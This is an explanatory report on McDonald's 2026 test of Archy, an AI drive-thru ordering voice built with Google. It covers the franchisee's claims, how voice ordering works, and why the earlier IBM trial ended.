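# McDonald's AI drive-thru ordering test and the customer backlash

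## What is McDonald's testing, and who has said what about it?

McDonald's is testing an AI voice called Archy that takes drive-thru orders at five restaurants in the United States. Archy is part of ArchIQ, a larger AI system that McDonald's is building with Google to help run its restaurants. ArchIQ also handles stock, staff scheduling, equipment and checks on orders. The test became public in June 2026, and as of early December, McDonald's does not appear to have extended it to more restaurants.

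The test covers only five restaurants. McDonald's has roughly 14,000 in the US, according to the consumer technology site Techlicious (2026). But drive-thrus bring in 70% of McDonald's US sales, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Fired Its AI. Now It’s Back With Google’s*, so an AI voice system that worked well enough to use at every restaurant would change how most of the chain's American customers order.

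Voice ordering is software that listens to a spoken order, replies aloud and enters the order in the till. Escalation is when the software hands an order to a human worker. Order accuracy is the share of orders that are correct, although some studies check the order in the till and others check the food in the bag. The share of orders that the software finishes alone does not measure accuracy, because an order can go through without escalation and still be wrong.

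Franchisees are independent owners who run restaurants under the McDonald's brand and pay the company rent and fees. They run about 95% of the chain's more than 46,000 restaurants worldwide, Estrada reported in *McDonald’s bets $8.5 billion on a productivity makeover* (2026). Much of what the press first reported about Archy came from one franchisee.

### What a customer meets

The best public account of an order comes from a video this franchisee posted on X, which ABC News described in *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026). The driver pulls up, hears a greeting and speaks the order. If the driver changes something or makes a special request, the software pauses to process it. A screen then shows the final order and the total, and the voice prompts the driver to "pull ahead" for pickup.

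Customers can order in English or Spanish. According to the franchisee, Archy can also respond when a repeat customer asks, "Can I get my usual?" That would require a way to link the customer to earlier orders.

The video is a demonstration, and its owner clearly likes the product. The verdict on X was "Impressive for a new test." One smooth order gives a fair idea of the steps, but it shows very little about how often the process fails and a worker has to take over.

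### From the June convention to December

McDonald's announced a new company strategy, McDonald's NEXT, on Monday 1 June 2026 at its Worldwide Convention in Las Vegas, which Quartz (2026) described as a gathering every two years for franchisees, suppliers and employees. In a message to the whole McDonald's system the same day, *Our Next Era of Growth & Productivity*, chief executive Chris Kempczinski (2026) observed that customers have fewer chances to deal with staff as "more of the customer journey becomes automated", and argued that the remaining contact therefore has to be friendlier. The message does not mention Archy, ArchIQ or Google. Reuters (2026) also reported, in *McDonald's unveils new corporate strategy to make stores 'easier to run'*, that automation was among the strategy's aims and that the financial figures would come at an investor event in September.

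Restaurant Business' *McDonald’s next evolution includes menu, service and technology upgrades* described ArchIQ as a new AI-based operating system for restaurants and reported that McDonald's was testing voice ordering with Google at five drive-thrus. The voice was nicknamed Archy. McDonald's ended an earlier trial of automated ordering, with IBM, in 2024.

The X account @McFranchisee, whose owner posts anonymously as a McDonald's franchisee, posted the video and a set of performance figures on 2 June. *McDonald’s to replace drive-thru workers with AI called Archy?* gives that date, but it comes from Clownfish TV, a pop-culture site that is not a strong source. Clownfish TV also places the post three days before the convention reveal, which cannot be right if McDonald's made the announcement on 1 June.

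General news outlets reported the story later, between 5 and 8 June. The Washington Times (2026) reported on 5 June that McDonald's had confirmed the number of test restaurants but had not named them, and that there was no timeline for using Archy more widely. The Independent published a story on 7 June, which Newswav carried as *McDonald’s is testing a major change to how its drive-thrus operate*. ABC News and Fox's local stations followed on 8 June. By then, most replies to the franchisee's post were negative.

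McDonald's gave much more detail at its investor day on 23 September, at its Chicago headquarters. Durbin (2026) covered the meeting for the Associated Press in *McDonald’s bets $8.5 billion on a sweeping restaurant makeover*. The company said Archy had a 90% accuracy rate in English and Spanish. Its chief financial officer, Ian Borden, estimated that Archy could eventually save a typical restaurant at least 50 hours of labor a week. Kempczinski told investors that customers in the test had responded well. The announcements were part of an $8.5 billion program to modernize restaurants, which took most of the headlines.

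Little further news of the test appeared in the autumn. On 1 October, Tech Times UK's *McDonald's Gives AI Another Shot* (2026) described Archy as still in testing. When the company reported its third-quarter results, Kempczinski promised to keep "investing behind McDonald's Next at scale", a remark about the whole strategy that Gritton quoted in *McDonald’s looks to value, digital offers to reignite U.S. growth* (2026). On 6 December, Crowley's *5 Big Changes Coming To McDonald's In 2027* (2026) listed drive-thru ordering among the areas McDonald's plans to change in 2027.

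### The company's claims and the franchisee's

In June the company's own contribution was small. It had told the press that the test covered five US restaurants, that Google was its partner, and that the voice belonged to a wider system called ArchIQ. Nearly everything else in the coverage came from @McFranchisee:

- Archy had processed more than one million transactions.
- It had completed about 90% of them without escalation.
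- It worked in both English and Spanish.
- Every McDonald's in the US was receiving Google hardware, ahead of a broader rollout.

The Washington Times noted that McDonald's had not confirmed the performance figures or that the system can take orders in two languages. Many readers will have seen the figures without that warning.

Techlicious described the account's owner as somebody involved in the trial, but Clownfish TV quoted the owner as having "found out today that Google is behind this project". A person running one of the five restaurants would presumably have known whose software was taking the orders. It seems more likely that the post came from a franchisee who had just learned about the project, perhaps at the convention. The figures would then be second-hand, taken from a company presentation rather than the franchisee's own experience. They could still be accurate, since McDonald's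 may well have shown them to its franchisees.

The investor day settled one of the four claims outright. McDonald's itself now describes Archy as able to take orders in English and Spanish.

McDonald's said in September that the system was 90% accurate, while the franchisee said that 90% of orders needed no human help. Either figure could be true without the other, so the company's figure doesn't confirm the franchisee's.

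McDonald's does not seem to have confirmed the million transactions, and a rough calculation gives some reason for caution. Clownfish TV took the figure to cover the five test restaurants, which would mean an average of 200,000 orders at each. According to company figures in Estrada's report, McDonald's serves more than 70 million customers a day in about 46,000 restaurants, or roughly 1,500 per restaurant. If 70% of them use the drive-thru, a restaurant takes a little under 1,100 drive-thru orders a day and needs about six months to reach 200,000. This crude estimate treats a share of sales as a share of customers, counts every customer as one order, and assumes that the test restaurants are about as busy as the world average. If it is roughly right, Archy would have had to take nearly every drive-thru order at all five restaurants since about the end of 2025. That is possible, and the start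 date of the test does not seem to be public. If the test began later, the million probably includes orders from somewhere else.

The hardware claim also has no public confirmation. According to the account, the equipment is Google Edge Cloud, a computer that runs software inside the restaurant instead of in a distant data center. Clownfish TV concluded from this that McDonald's had already decided to put Archy everywhere and was using the five restaurants only to refine it. The evidence does not establish this, because the computer could equally serve the parts of ArchIQ that track stock or plan shifts. McDonald's would therefore have reason to install it even if the drive-thru voice failed.

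### Are the five restaurants near Chicago?

Some reports place the test in the Chicago area, while others give only the United States as the location. The Chicago detail probably comes from one piece of reporting that Fox shared among its stations. FOX 9 in Minneapolis published it in *McDonald’s testing AI-powered drive-thrus*, and Fox's Orlando station ran the same story under the same title, with the byline of Weaver (2026). Techlicious repeated the location and credited it to Fox 10 in Phoenix.

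The test is probably in the Chicago area, though the evidence for this is one Fox story and not a public statement by McDonald's. The company declined to name the restaurants when Techlicious was writing, so outsiders can't easily check. The passage in the Fox story that gives the location also calls the test part of the company's "test-and-learn approach to innovation", which sounds like press-office language, so the reporter may have got the location from the press office too. Chicago would also be a sensible choice because engineers and managers at headquarters could easily visit the restaurants.

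### Does the 2027 rollout include Archy?

In June, FOX 9 reported that McDonald's had not confirmed plans to expand beyond the test. That changed at the company's investor day. On 29 September, PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) reported that McDonald's would deploy ArchIQ across its network, starting in the US in 2027.

It is harder to tell whether that date applies to the drive-thru voice, partly because journalists have used the two names loosely. Restaurant Business used ArchIQ for the operating system and Archy for the voice. ABC News called ArchIQ an "AI ordering platform", and in June PYMNTS treated Archy as a nickname for ArchIQ. Anyone who learned the names that way will take "ArchIQ in 2027" to mean "the talking drive-thru in 2027".

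Some evidence supports that reading. PYMNTS reported in September that the system McDonald's will deploy handles drive-thru orders as well as tracking stock and verifying bags. Estrada wrote that the company plans to use ArchIQ at scale to improve restaurant operations, "including the drive-thru". But an improvement at the drive-thru need not involve a voice. It could be a scale that detects a missing burger before the bag reaches the window.

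Other reports suggest a slower schedule for Archy. Durbin writes that McDonald's "is deploying" ArchIQ, but that Archy "could eventually" save labor. QSR Web's *McDonald's commits $8.5B to restaurant modernization* (2026), which summarizes the company's news release, describes ArchIQ as a central part of the strategy but gives no separate date for Archy.

2027 is best understood as the year McDonald's starts installing ArchIQ in the US. Archy is part of the package the company intends to deploy, and the savings Borden described depend on Archy spreading well beyond five restaurants. But McDonald's does not seem to have published a date for Archy or said how many restaurants will have it by any given year.

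Parts of the system can reach restaurants at very different times. PYMNTS counts weighing bags among ArchIQ's functions, and scales that help check orders were already in 10,000 restaurants worldwide by September. McDonald's expects to have them in 20,000 by 2028. Another part of the system is in five restaurants.

The size of the test is another reason to doubt that a national launch of Archy is close. To choose between two everyday value menus in the autumn of 2026, McDonald's ran an eight-week test at about 1,900 restaurants, with a national program to follow in early 2027. The comparison is imperfect because changing prices is much easier than installing a voice system. Even so, McDonald's would probably try Archy in hundreds of restaurants, in places with different accents, menus and traffic, before putting it in all of them.

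Franchisees will affect the pace too. Borden told investors that the company would phase in its investments as markets and owners became ready for them, so a start in 2027 could leave many restaurants waiting for years. Jonathan Maze, the editor-in-chief of Restaurant Business, told ABC News in June that he could imagine a McDonald's where no human takes an order, but put it "five, 10 years down the line".

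## How does the system take an order?

McDonald's has disclosed only a few details of how Archy works and does not seem to have published a technical description. The franchisee's video shows the process only from the outside. The best guide to what happens inside is how voice ordering generally works, though Archy may differ in the details.

### From sound to words

An order usually begins when a sensor under the pavement detects a car. The software plays a greeting, and a microphone near the menu board records the reply. The driver is a meter or more away, and the microphone also picks up the engine, wind, rain, the radio, passengers and, at a two-lane restaurant, the customer at the other order point. A worker with a headset hears the same noise, but people are good at following one voice among several and at guessing a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

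The software therefore tries to remove the noise first. An idling engine is fairly easy to filter out because its sound is steady, so the software can measure it while nobody is talking and then subtract it. A child shouting from the back seat is much harder because that is speech too. With two or more microphones, the software can compare when a sound reaches each one and favor whatever comes from the driver's window. It also has to cancel its own voice, which the microphone picks up from the loudspeaker.

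A strong noise filter may also remove parts of words, because consonants such as "f", "s" and "th" are quiet and resemble wind. A badly timed gust has the same effect. If "without mayo" loses its second syllable, the software gets "with mayo", a plausible request with the opposite meaning.

Next, the software has to detect that the driver has finished speaking. The simplest method is to wait for a fixed length of silence. If the software waits half a second, it replies quickly but interrupts people who stop to read the menu. If it waits a second and a half, it interrupts less, but every reply feels slow. No setting suits everyone, because many drivers are still choosing while they talk. Better systems also use the pitch of the voice and the words themselves, since "and a large" is obviously unfinished and "and a large Coke, that's it" is complete.

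The software can get an order wrong by misjudging when the driver has finished, even if it transcribes every recorded word correctly. It may reply while the driver is still correcting the order and miss the correction. It may also mistake a passenger's chatter for part of the order, then wait too long to reply or add food nobody wanted.

Speech recognition software then turns the recording into text. It picks the sequence of words that best fits the sounds, taking into account which words are likely to follow each other. A general-purpose recognizer can easily transcribe "McChicken" as "make chicken", so developers usually set it to favor names from the menu. This fixes many errors but introduces a few others, since the software is now more likely to transcribe a stray remark about chicken as "McChicken".

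The recognizer also has to handle regional differences in speech. Restaurant Business' *McDonald's gives drive-thru voice AI another shot*, an opinion piece from the week of the June convention, argued that the dialects and ordering styles of urban New York, rural Iowa, Montana and the Texas border make a single system "challenging at best". Recognition errors are more common for some groups of speakers than for others. Archy takes orders in English and Spanish, but McDonald's has not explained how the system chooses between them or what happens when a driver uses both in one sentence.

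### From words to an order

The till needs a spoken order broken down into items, sizes, quantities and changes, each with a code that the restaurant's software recognizes. The ordering software therefore matches "McChicken" to a menu item and "without mayo" to a modifier, which is a permitted change to an item. It also has to attach the modifier to the right item. If someone orders "a Big Mac and a McDouble with no pickles", it isn't clear whether the pickles should come off one burger or both.

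The software also needs a current menu, because breakfast ends, items sell out, and ice cream machines break. If nobody has updated the menu, the software can correctly take an order for something the kitchen can't make.

While the driver talks, the software keeps a running order. This is a structured record, separate from the transcript, that changes as the driver adds or corrects things. Suppose a driver says, "Two McChickens, one without mayo, actually make it three, and a large Coke." The software then offers fries, and the driver accepts a medium portion. A McChicken normally comes with mayonnaise, so the record should develop like this:

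| What the driver says | Stored order afterwards |
|---|---|
| "Two McChickens" | 2 McChickens |
| "one without mayo" | 1 McChicken; 1 McChicken, no mayo |
| "actually make it three" | 2 McChickens; 1 McChicken, no mayo |
| "and a large Coke" | 2 McChickens; 1 McChicken, no mayo; 1 large Coke |
| "Sure, a medium" (after the offer of fries) | 2 McChickens; 1 McChicken, no mayo; 1 large Coke; 1 medium fries |

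The second line is easy to get wrong. "One without mayo" describes one of the two sandwiches the driver has already ordered, but software that treats each phrase as a new item would store three.

The third line is harder because "it" is ambiguous. The driver most likely wants three sandwiches in total, with mayonnaise on two of them. But "make it three" could refer to the sandwiches without mayonnaise, which would give one ordinary McChicken and three plain ones. If the software treats "three" as an addition, the driver ends up with five. A worker could make the same mistakes but would probably ask what the driver meant.

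Older ordering software relied on fixed patterns, such as a number followed by an item and then a change, and often failed on sentences like this one. Large language models, the technology behind modern chatbots, handle corrections much better because they can use the whole conversation to interpret a phrase. *McDonald’s tests Archy, its AI drive-thru voice* (Constantin, 2026) describes ArchIQ as a generative AI system, so Archy probably uses a large language model, though McDonald's does not seem to have said which one.

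### Questions, suggestions and the final check

Some orders leave out details the software needs. The driver in the example asked for a large Coke, but if the driver had only said "a Coke", the software would have had to ask for the size or assume one. Asking takes longer, but if the software assumes a medium, it will sometimes be wrong, and the customer may not notice until the drink arrives.

The software can also suggest extra items. Tech Times UK listed this among Archy's functions, making it one of the few steps with specific information about the McDonald's test. A simple version follows rules, such as offering fries when an order has a sandwich but no side. A more elaborate one uses past sales to predict what the customer is likely to accept. McDonald's has experience with this sort of software because it used to own Dynamic Yield, a personalization company it sold to Mastercard in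 2021.

According to Restaurant Business, drive-thru AI has raised the average bill because the software always suggests adding something. A worker may forget to ask, or skip the question when the line is long. Higher bills give restaurants a reason to want voice ordering even if it saves no labor. But they are poor evidence that customers like the software, since some may say yes just to finish ordering faster.

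Suggesting extra items creates another chance for error. If a driver says "yeah" to a passenger just after the system offers fries, the system may add them to the order. "I'm good" usually means no, but a system that puts too much weight on the word "good" could treat it as a yes.

Before the order goes to the kitchen, the customer needs a chance to check it. Some systems read the items back aloud, and others show them on a screen. Archy shows them on a screen and may also read them back. This check is probably the most useful safeguard because it can catch a mistake from any earlier step. The driver who wanted three sandwiches can see five on the screen. But the check only works if the driver looks, and a display that shortens "McChicken, no mayo" to "McChicken" would hide the detail that needs checking.

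The software then sends the order to the till, which calculates the price and passes the items to the kitchen screens. Errors are less common at this step, but the code for a sandwich may be out of date, or a special request may have no code. For example, the system might reply "of course" to a driver who asks for the fries in a separate bag, but never send that request to the kitchen.

An AI ordering system can hand an order to a worker at any point, typically when the recognizer's confidence score is low, two or three attempts at the same item have failed, or the driver asks about allergies or asks for a person. In some systems, a worker also listens through a headset and can step in. The franchisee says Archy hands over some orders too, but McDonald's has not said what triggers a handover.

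The choice of triggers strongly affects the share of orders completed without escalation, which the franchisee reported as 90%. A restaurant could raise that share by making the software escalate less readily, but more orders would then be wrong. If the worker who takes over can see the running order, the customer only has to explain the problem. Otherwise the customer has to start again, which is one of the most annoying outcomes.

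### How to stop an absurd order

Checking each item against the menu blocks many strange orders. If the recognizer turns "large Coke" into "large coat", the software won't find that item and can look for a similar name or ask again. It can also reject combinations that make no sense, such as bacon in a Coke. Many restaurants already have rules for this, because their tills and self-service kiosks need them too.

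The menu check doesn't catch unreasonable quantities, however. A man once ordered 18,000 waters at Taco Bell, and Restaurant Business reported that the chain had to rethink its use of the technology. That order would pass the menu check because water is a real item. To block it, the software needs a limit on how many of one item a customer can buy, and probably another on the total price.

A limit of five per item would stop most pranks, but it would also get in the way of a parent buying burgers for a football team. A restaurant might let the software accept up to 20 of an item and send anything larger to a worker, who can tell a prank from a real group order. The limit should also apply to the running total, so that a customer can't get around it by asking for 20 waters again and again.

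These checks should run outside the language model, in ordinary software that tests every change to the order. A developer can instruct a model to refuse silly quantities, but a determined customer may find wording that gets around the instruction. A fixed limit in the ordering software applies however the customer phrases the request. Whether Archy has such limits is not public, though it would be surprising if McDonald's had left them out after what happened at Taco Bell.

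The errors that produce funny videos are the easiest to block, but no menu rule or quantity limit will catch a plausible mistake. Five McChickens is a normal order, and so is a McChicken with mayonnaise. Plausible mistakes are the ones that annoy ordinary customers, and the software has to rely on the customer to notice them.

### Several components or one model?

The steps above are handled by a chain of four programs, which clean the sound, transcribe the speech, update the order and speak the reply. This design is easy to inspect. If a customer gets the wrong sandwich, an engineer can check the transcript to see whether the recognizer wrote the wrong word or the ordering software misinterpreted the right one. The company can also replace the recognizer without changing the other programs.

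Errors can build up from one step to the next. If each of five steps handles 98% of orders correctly, the mistakes are independent, and nothing later repairs them, about 90% of orders will come out right (0.98 to the fifth power is 0.904). Real systems do somewhat better because a language model can often repair a bad transcript. For example, it can easily work out that "two make chickens" means two McChickens.

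A chain also loses information when it turns speech into text. The transcript "one without mayo actually make it three" does not show where the driver paused or which word they stressed, clues that would help a listener work out what "it" means.

A speech-to-speech model takes in sound and produces sound, without a separate transcript in between. It can use tone and hesitation and start replying sooner, and it may be better at judging whether a driver has finished or is only thinking. But it is harder to find out why it made a mistake. It might also say one thing and enter another, so the driver hears "no mayo" but the kitchen gets an order for a standard McChicken.

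Even with a single model, the restaurant needs a written order so it can charge for the food and cook it. The model would send commands such as "add one large Coke" to ordinary ordering software, which would check them against the menu and the quantity limits. The read-back should come from the order stored in that software, not from the model's account of the conversation. A screen that shows the order directly from the till does this well, since the customer sees what the kitchen will see.

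For a drive-thru, the chain of separate components seems safer when engine noise and accents are the main problem, because engineers can test and tune the speech recognizer separately. The single model is more attractive if the main complaint is stilted conversation. McDonald's has not disclosed which design Archy uses, and the video doesn't settle it, because a pause after a customer changes an order could come from either design.

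### Why put a computer in the restaurant?

People usually answer each other within about a fifth of a second. A pause of more than a second starts to feel like a problem, and drive-thru customers tend to fill it by repeating the order. The software then receives two overlapping versions of the same request and may well store both.

Edge computing is one way to reduce the delay, because a restaurant that runs software on its own computer doesn't have to send each recording to a distant data center. Constantin reported in late September that ArchIQ runs on Google Cloud edge computers inside the restaurants. "This allows our AI models to make accurate split-second decisions," said Brian Rice, the chief information officer of McDonald's.

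Moving the computer into the restaurant would probably speed up conversation only modestly. Suppose the software waits 600 milliseconds to be sure the driver has finished, takes 400 to prepare a reply and another 150 to start speaking, for a total of 1.15 seconds before any network delay. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of Archy. On a good connection, a round trip to a data center might add 50 to 100 milliseconds, so eliminating it would cut the wait by less than a tenth. Better detection of when the driver has stopped talking would save more.

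Reliability may be the stronger argument for local processing. Connections sometimes slow down or fail, and a drive-thru voice that freezes for four seconds at lunchtime is worse than one that is always slightly slow. GuruFocus' *McDonald's (MCD) Partners with Google Cloud to Enhance AI and Edge Computing* (2025) credited Rice with a similar point, that local processing matters most where network connections are unreliable. GuruFocus is an investor site and not a strong source, but the reasoning is sound.

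A computer that fits in a restaurant's back office has much less computing power than a data center, so it may have to run a smaller model that handles complicated orders less well. Many systems therefore split the work, with quick tasks done on site and more demanding ones in the cloud. Rice's remark was about the company's AI models in general, so it does not establish that every part of Archy runs inside the restaurant.

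The computers come from a partnership with Google that is older than the Archy test. The two companies announced it in a joint statement on 6 December 2023 (McDonald's, 2023; Google Cloud, 2023). The plan was to install Google Distributed Cloud, a package of hardware and software, in thousands of restaurants, with the first upgrades due in 2024. Restaurants could then use programs in the cloud and also run software on site "as needed". A dedicated Google team in Chicago, near the McDonald's innovation center Speedee Labs, would work on uses of generative AI.

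CIO Dive noted that companies had earlier moved their servers from their own buildings to central data centers. McDonald's was moving some of that computing power back on site, though Google Cloud would manage the servers. In PEX Network's *McDonald's digital transformation is redefining fast food*, Rice described the resulting platform, which McDonald's calls Edge, as a way to bring cloud capabilities into restaurants.

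The 2023 statement, made while IBM's drive-thru trial was still running, covers the mobile app, the self-service kiosks and the monitoring of kitchen equipment, but does not mention voice ordering. McDonald's therefore had other reasons to install these computers well before Archy became public.

The franchisee's claim in June that every US restaurant was receiving Google hardware now looks broadly right. By September, the computers were in thousands of McDonald's restaurants, and the company expected to finish the US installation in 2027, according to Constantin.

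### What else does ArchIQ do?

Customers don't see most of what ArchIQ does. The Washington Times reported that McDonald's describes the system as a way to streamline kitchen operations and reduce unnecessary work for staff. ArchIQ also tracks stock, plans shifts and uses cameras to monitor kitchen equipment.

McDonald's has given few details of how these parts work. Software for stock and scheduling generally starts with a forecast of hourly sales, based on past sales and factors such as the weather or a local game. The forecast guides how much food to order and cook, and how many people to schedule. Equipment monitoring is meant to detect when a machine such as a fryer is drifting from its normal behavior, before it breaks down.

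The company also said ArchIQ can cut food waste by 15%. That is plausible, because a restaurant that predicts demand better will throw away less cooked food. But McDonald's does not seem to have published the test behind the figure, and a restaurant that already wastes little would have less to gain.

The scales are the part most closely connected to Archy. Software can add up the expected weight of everything in an order and compare the total with the weight of the packed bag. If the bag is too light, a worker checks it before it leaves the window. This works well for large items, such as a missing McChicken in the example. It would not catch mayonnaise added by mistake, because a spoonful weighs less than the normal difference between two portions of fries.

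A scale also can't detect that an order was entered wrong, because it compares the bag's weight with the order in the till. If Archy enters five sandwiches for a driver who wanted three, and the kitchen packs five, the weight will match. The customer has to catch that mistake by checking the screen.

Kempczinski attributed Archy's good reception in the test to more accurate orders, Durbin reported. If the test restaurants also weigh their bags, some of that improvement could come from the scales. To measure Archy's contribution, McDonald's would have to compare restaurants that have both Archy and the scales with restaurants that have only the scales.

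## Why did the earlier trial with IBM end?

McDonald's ended its first AI drive-thru ordering trial, with IBM, in the summer of 2024, about three years after telling investors about it, and never gave a detailed reason. The most likely explanation is that the software got too many orders wrong to justify its running costs. McDonald's also had a new partnership with Google by then, which gave it another possible supplier.

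### From Apprente to IBM

McDonald's was already testing voice ordering in a Chicago suburb by June 2019, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the trade news site Restaurant Dive. On 10 September that year, the company announced that it would buy Apprente, a two-year-old start-up in Mountain View, California, that made software for taking spoken orders. In its news release, *McDonald’s to Acquire Apprente, An Early Stage Leader in Voice Technology* (2019), McDonald's said it had evaluated the product in test restaurants. Apprente had aimed to handle several languages, different accents and orders with many items.

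Apprente's staff became McD Tech Labs, a new unit inside McDonald's. Itamar Arel, the Apprente co-founder who ran it, later told the podcast host Alejandro Cremades that the team grew from about 20 people to almost 100 and had a budget of around $40 million a year. As an independent company, Apprente had raised about $10 million in total.

On 2 June 2021, Kempczinski told an investor conference that about ten Chicago-area restaurants were using the system. Ruggless (2021), in *McDonald’s tests automated drive-thru order-taking in Chicago area*, quoted him as expecting "a voice in the drive-thru" in five years, but not "in the next year or so". He called the step from ten restaurants to 14,000 "a big leap" because menus, promotions, dialects and weather all vary. *McDonald’s Installs Voice Assistant at 10 Chicago Drive-Thrus, Faces Immediate Legal Challenge* (2021) reported that the test quickly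 drew a lawsuit over voice data.

Kempczinski told the same investors that McDonald's did not want to develop technology in the long run. It would buy a company, speed up its work for a short time and then find a partner to take over. IBM became that partner. In a joint statement on 27 October 2021, McDonald's (2021) and IBM announced that IBM would buy McD Tech Labs and work on more languages, dialects and menu variations. Restaurant Dive reported that Kempczinski called this work "beyond the scale of our core competencies". Arel gave Cremades a similar account, saying that new leaders had arrived and doubted that building advanced AI was a job for McDonald's.

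IBM soon lost some of the people who had built the system. It had to expand the system without Arel, who had led its development but left to start another voice company, Tenyx. *McDonald’s Expands Drive-Thru Voice Assistant Pilot After IBM’s McD Tech Acquisition* (2022) reported that almost all of the Apprente team had gone too. That may be true of the original 20 or so, but probably not of the whole unit, because Tenyx raised $15 million in its first funding round, far too little to support a group that had been spending $40 million a year.

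### What did the performance figures count?

Kempczinski gave investors two figures in 2021, which NBC Chicago reported separately. Order accuracy was about 85%, and a human had to take only about a fifth of orders, so the system completed about 80% without human help.

It isn't clear which orders the 85% covered. If it covered only those the software finished alone, the software was taking about 68% of all orders correctly and without help (0.80 × 0.85). If it covered every order at the ten restaurants, it also included orders that workers had helped with. Kempczinski does not seem to have said whether anyone compared the food in the bag with what the customer wanted, or only checked the order in the till.

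The 80% completion figure depended partly on how the staff behaved. Workers listening in tended to take over at the first question or pause, so McDonald's trained them to "just keep your hands off the steering wheel", as Kempczinski put it. Some of their interventions were probably unnecessary. But holding back also raises the figure when the software makes a real mistake, so part of the 80% may reflect the training rather than the software.

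Peter Saleh, a restaurant analyst at the brokerage BTIG, gathered reports from franchisees. In June 2022 he put order accuracy in the low 80% range at 24 Illinois restaurants, according to Restaurant Dive. McDonald's wanted at least 95% before expanding the system, but Saleh still thought it could be ready for wider use later that year.

In a later note, Saleh wrote that accuracy was still in the "low-to-mid 80 percent range" and that operating costs were high. *McOver! McDonald's ends its AI program for drive-throughs* (Dodds, 2024) quoted the note when the trial ended. Both of Saleh's figures are for accuracy, not escalation. However, they are franchisees' impressions passed on by an analyst, and he does not seem to have published how the restaurants measured accuracy.

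Accuracy therefore appears to have stayed flat or slipped a little while the trial grew from ten restaurants to about a hundred. At a busy drive-thru where the software takes 800 orders a day, raising accuracy from 85% to 95% would cut the number of wrong orders from 120 to 40.

### What went wrong in the videos?

Most people who know about the trial know it from customers' videos. *McDonald’s new A.I. ordering system isn’t going exactly to plan* (Pringle, 2023) described two that were spreading on TikTok in February 2023.

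In the first, Madilynn Cameron tries to order a large water and a cup of ice cream. The software adds butter, ketchup and eventually a caramel sundae to her order. It seems to have accepted poor matches when it should have asked again. Her protests may have made things worse, because software that misses the "not" in "Not a ketchup packet!" would process it as a request for ketchup.

In the second, Ren Adams wanted a hash brown, a sweet tea and a Coke. By her account, a car pulled up at the other order point and the software added that driver's Diet Coke to her order. When she objected, it removed the drink and changed her one sweet tea to nine. Her screenshot still lists a large Diet Coke, so she may have misremembered a detail, or the software may have recorded her own Coke as a Diet Coke. If her account is right, the system picked up speech from the wrong lane and then misapplied a correction.

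A third video shows a screen filling with McNuggets meals while a customer laughs and tells the software to stop. The total passed $250, according to Business Insider's *TikTokers are roasting McDonald's hilarious drive-thru AI order fails* (2023). A limit on quantity or price would have caught the error.

Some retellings made the errors sound worse than they were. NACS's *McDonald’s Ends AI Experiment at Drive-Thrus* (2024) repeated a New York Post report that the system had given a customer an ice cream cone topped with bacon. But in the video, as The Daily Dot's *‘Anything not to have to pay people to do the work’* describes it, the software adds bacon to an order for two cones before an employee steps in and takes the order correctly. Pringle likewise wrote that customers had "received" the unwanted items, although both women in her article saw the mistakes on the screen and drove away.

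The screen worked as intended in these cases, since the customers noticed the errors before paying. But McDonald's lost two sales, and a worker had to take the ice cream order anyway.

The videos can't show how common such errors were, because people rarely post videos of correct orders. But they are consistent with the published figures. If 100 restaurants each got 120 orders wrong a day, that would be 12,000 wrong orders daily, so a few were likely to be funny enough to spread.

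### The decision of June 2024

Mason Smoot, chief restaurant officer of McDonald's USA, told franchisees in a message in mid-June 2024 that the IBM partnership on automated ordering would end. The restaurants testing the system had to switch it off by 26 July. Restaurant Business obtained the message and published the news first. Morris (2024), in *McDonald’s just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead*, put the number of test restaurants at more than 100, while Nation's Restaurant News' *McDonald’s is ending its AI drive-thru test with IBM* put it at about 100. Either figure is less than 1% of the chain's US restaurants.

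Smoot wrote that there had been "successes to date" but that McDonald's saw an opportunity "to explore voice ordering solutions more broadly". This was the only reason the company gave. It declined to discuss accuracy, according to ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*.

McDonald's said the work with IBM had given it confidence that voice ordering "will be part of our restaurants’ future". It promised an "informed decision" on a future system by the end of 2024, but does not seem to have announced one by then.

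IBM defended its product as "fast and accurate in some of the most demanding conditions" and said it was in talks and trials with other restaurant chains. IBM and McDonald's continued to work together on other projects.

### Which explanation fits best?

Low accuracy is the best-supported explanation. Kempczinski's own figure was ten points below the reported target, and Saleh's figures suggest that the gap never closed. However, the evidence is weaker than the amount of coverage implies. Nation's Restaurant News, NACS and Dodds all gave accuracy percentages in the 80s when the trial ended, but the figures that can be traced come from Saleh, so these articles are not independent confirmation.

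Human workers make mistakes too. In the business-school case study *McDonald's*, Johnson (2025) cites a survey by the trade magazine QSR that put the chain's drive-thru accuracy at 88% in 2023. That figure may not be comparable with the software's 85%. If it is, the software was only three points worse than the restaurants' normal performance, and McDonald's was asking it to do better than its own staff. But the 88% may be the share of customers who got the right food, which would include the kitchen's mistakes, while the 85% may cover only the order in the till. In that case, if the kitchen packed 95% of orders correctly, about 81% of the software's customers would get what they asked for.

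Trouble with accents is better seen as a cause of the low accuracy than as a separate reason the trial ended. ABC News reported that unnamed people familiar with the technology had told CNBC it struggled with accents and dialects. *McDonald's pulls AI ordering from drive-thrus* (Tulfo, 2024) also mentions background noise. Both causes are plausible, particularly since McDonald's and IBM had listed dialects among the work still to do in 2021. But nobody seems to have published accuracy by accent or noise level, so it is impossible to say how many errors either one caused.

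The evidence on cost is Saleh's remark about high operating costs and his impression that franchisees saw little value in the test. Neither he nor McDonald's seems to have published an amount. The reasoning is still sound, because if a worker has to take every fifth order, somebody must always be ready with a headset. The restaurant then pays for the software and saves only part of that worker's time. Errors also add work, since staff have to remake food and calm customers. Cost and accuracy are therefore hard to separate, and a system with 95% accuracy might have been worth the same price.

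The choice of supplier probably explains when the trial ended. McDonald's had announced its partnership with Google six months earlier, and Tulfo read the company's message to franchisees as a hint that it would look beyond IBM. NACS noted speculation that Google would take over, which turned out to be right. But no public evidence shows that McDonald's had already chosen Google for voice ordering in June 2024, and McDonald's would have had little reason to look elsewhere if it had been happy with IBM's results.

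Better technology had also appeared during the trial. Apprente designed its system before large language models were widely available. By 2024, McDonald's could reasonably expect a newer system to understand customers better. That may explain why it dropped the IBM system but still planned to use AI ordering, though the company has not said so.

### What is different in 2026?

The most obvious change is that Google has replaced IBM as the supplier. IBM took over a system that another team had built for McDonald's, and then lost the head of that team. Google develops its own language models and had been testing drive-thru voice ordering with Wendy's since 2023.

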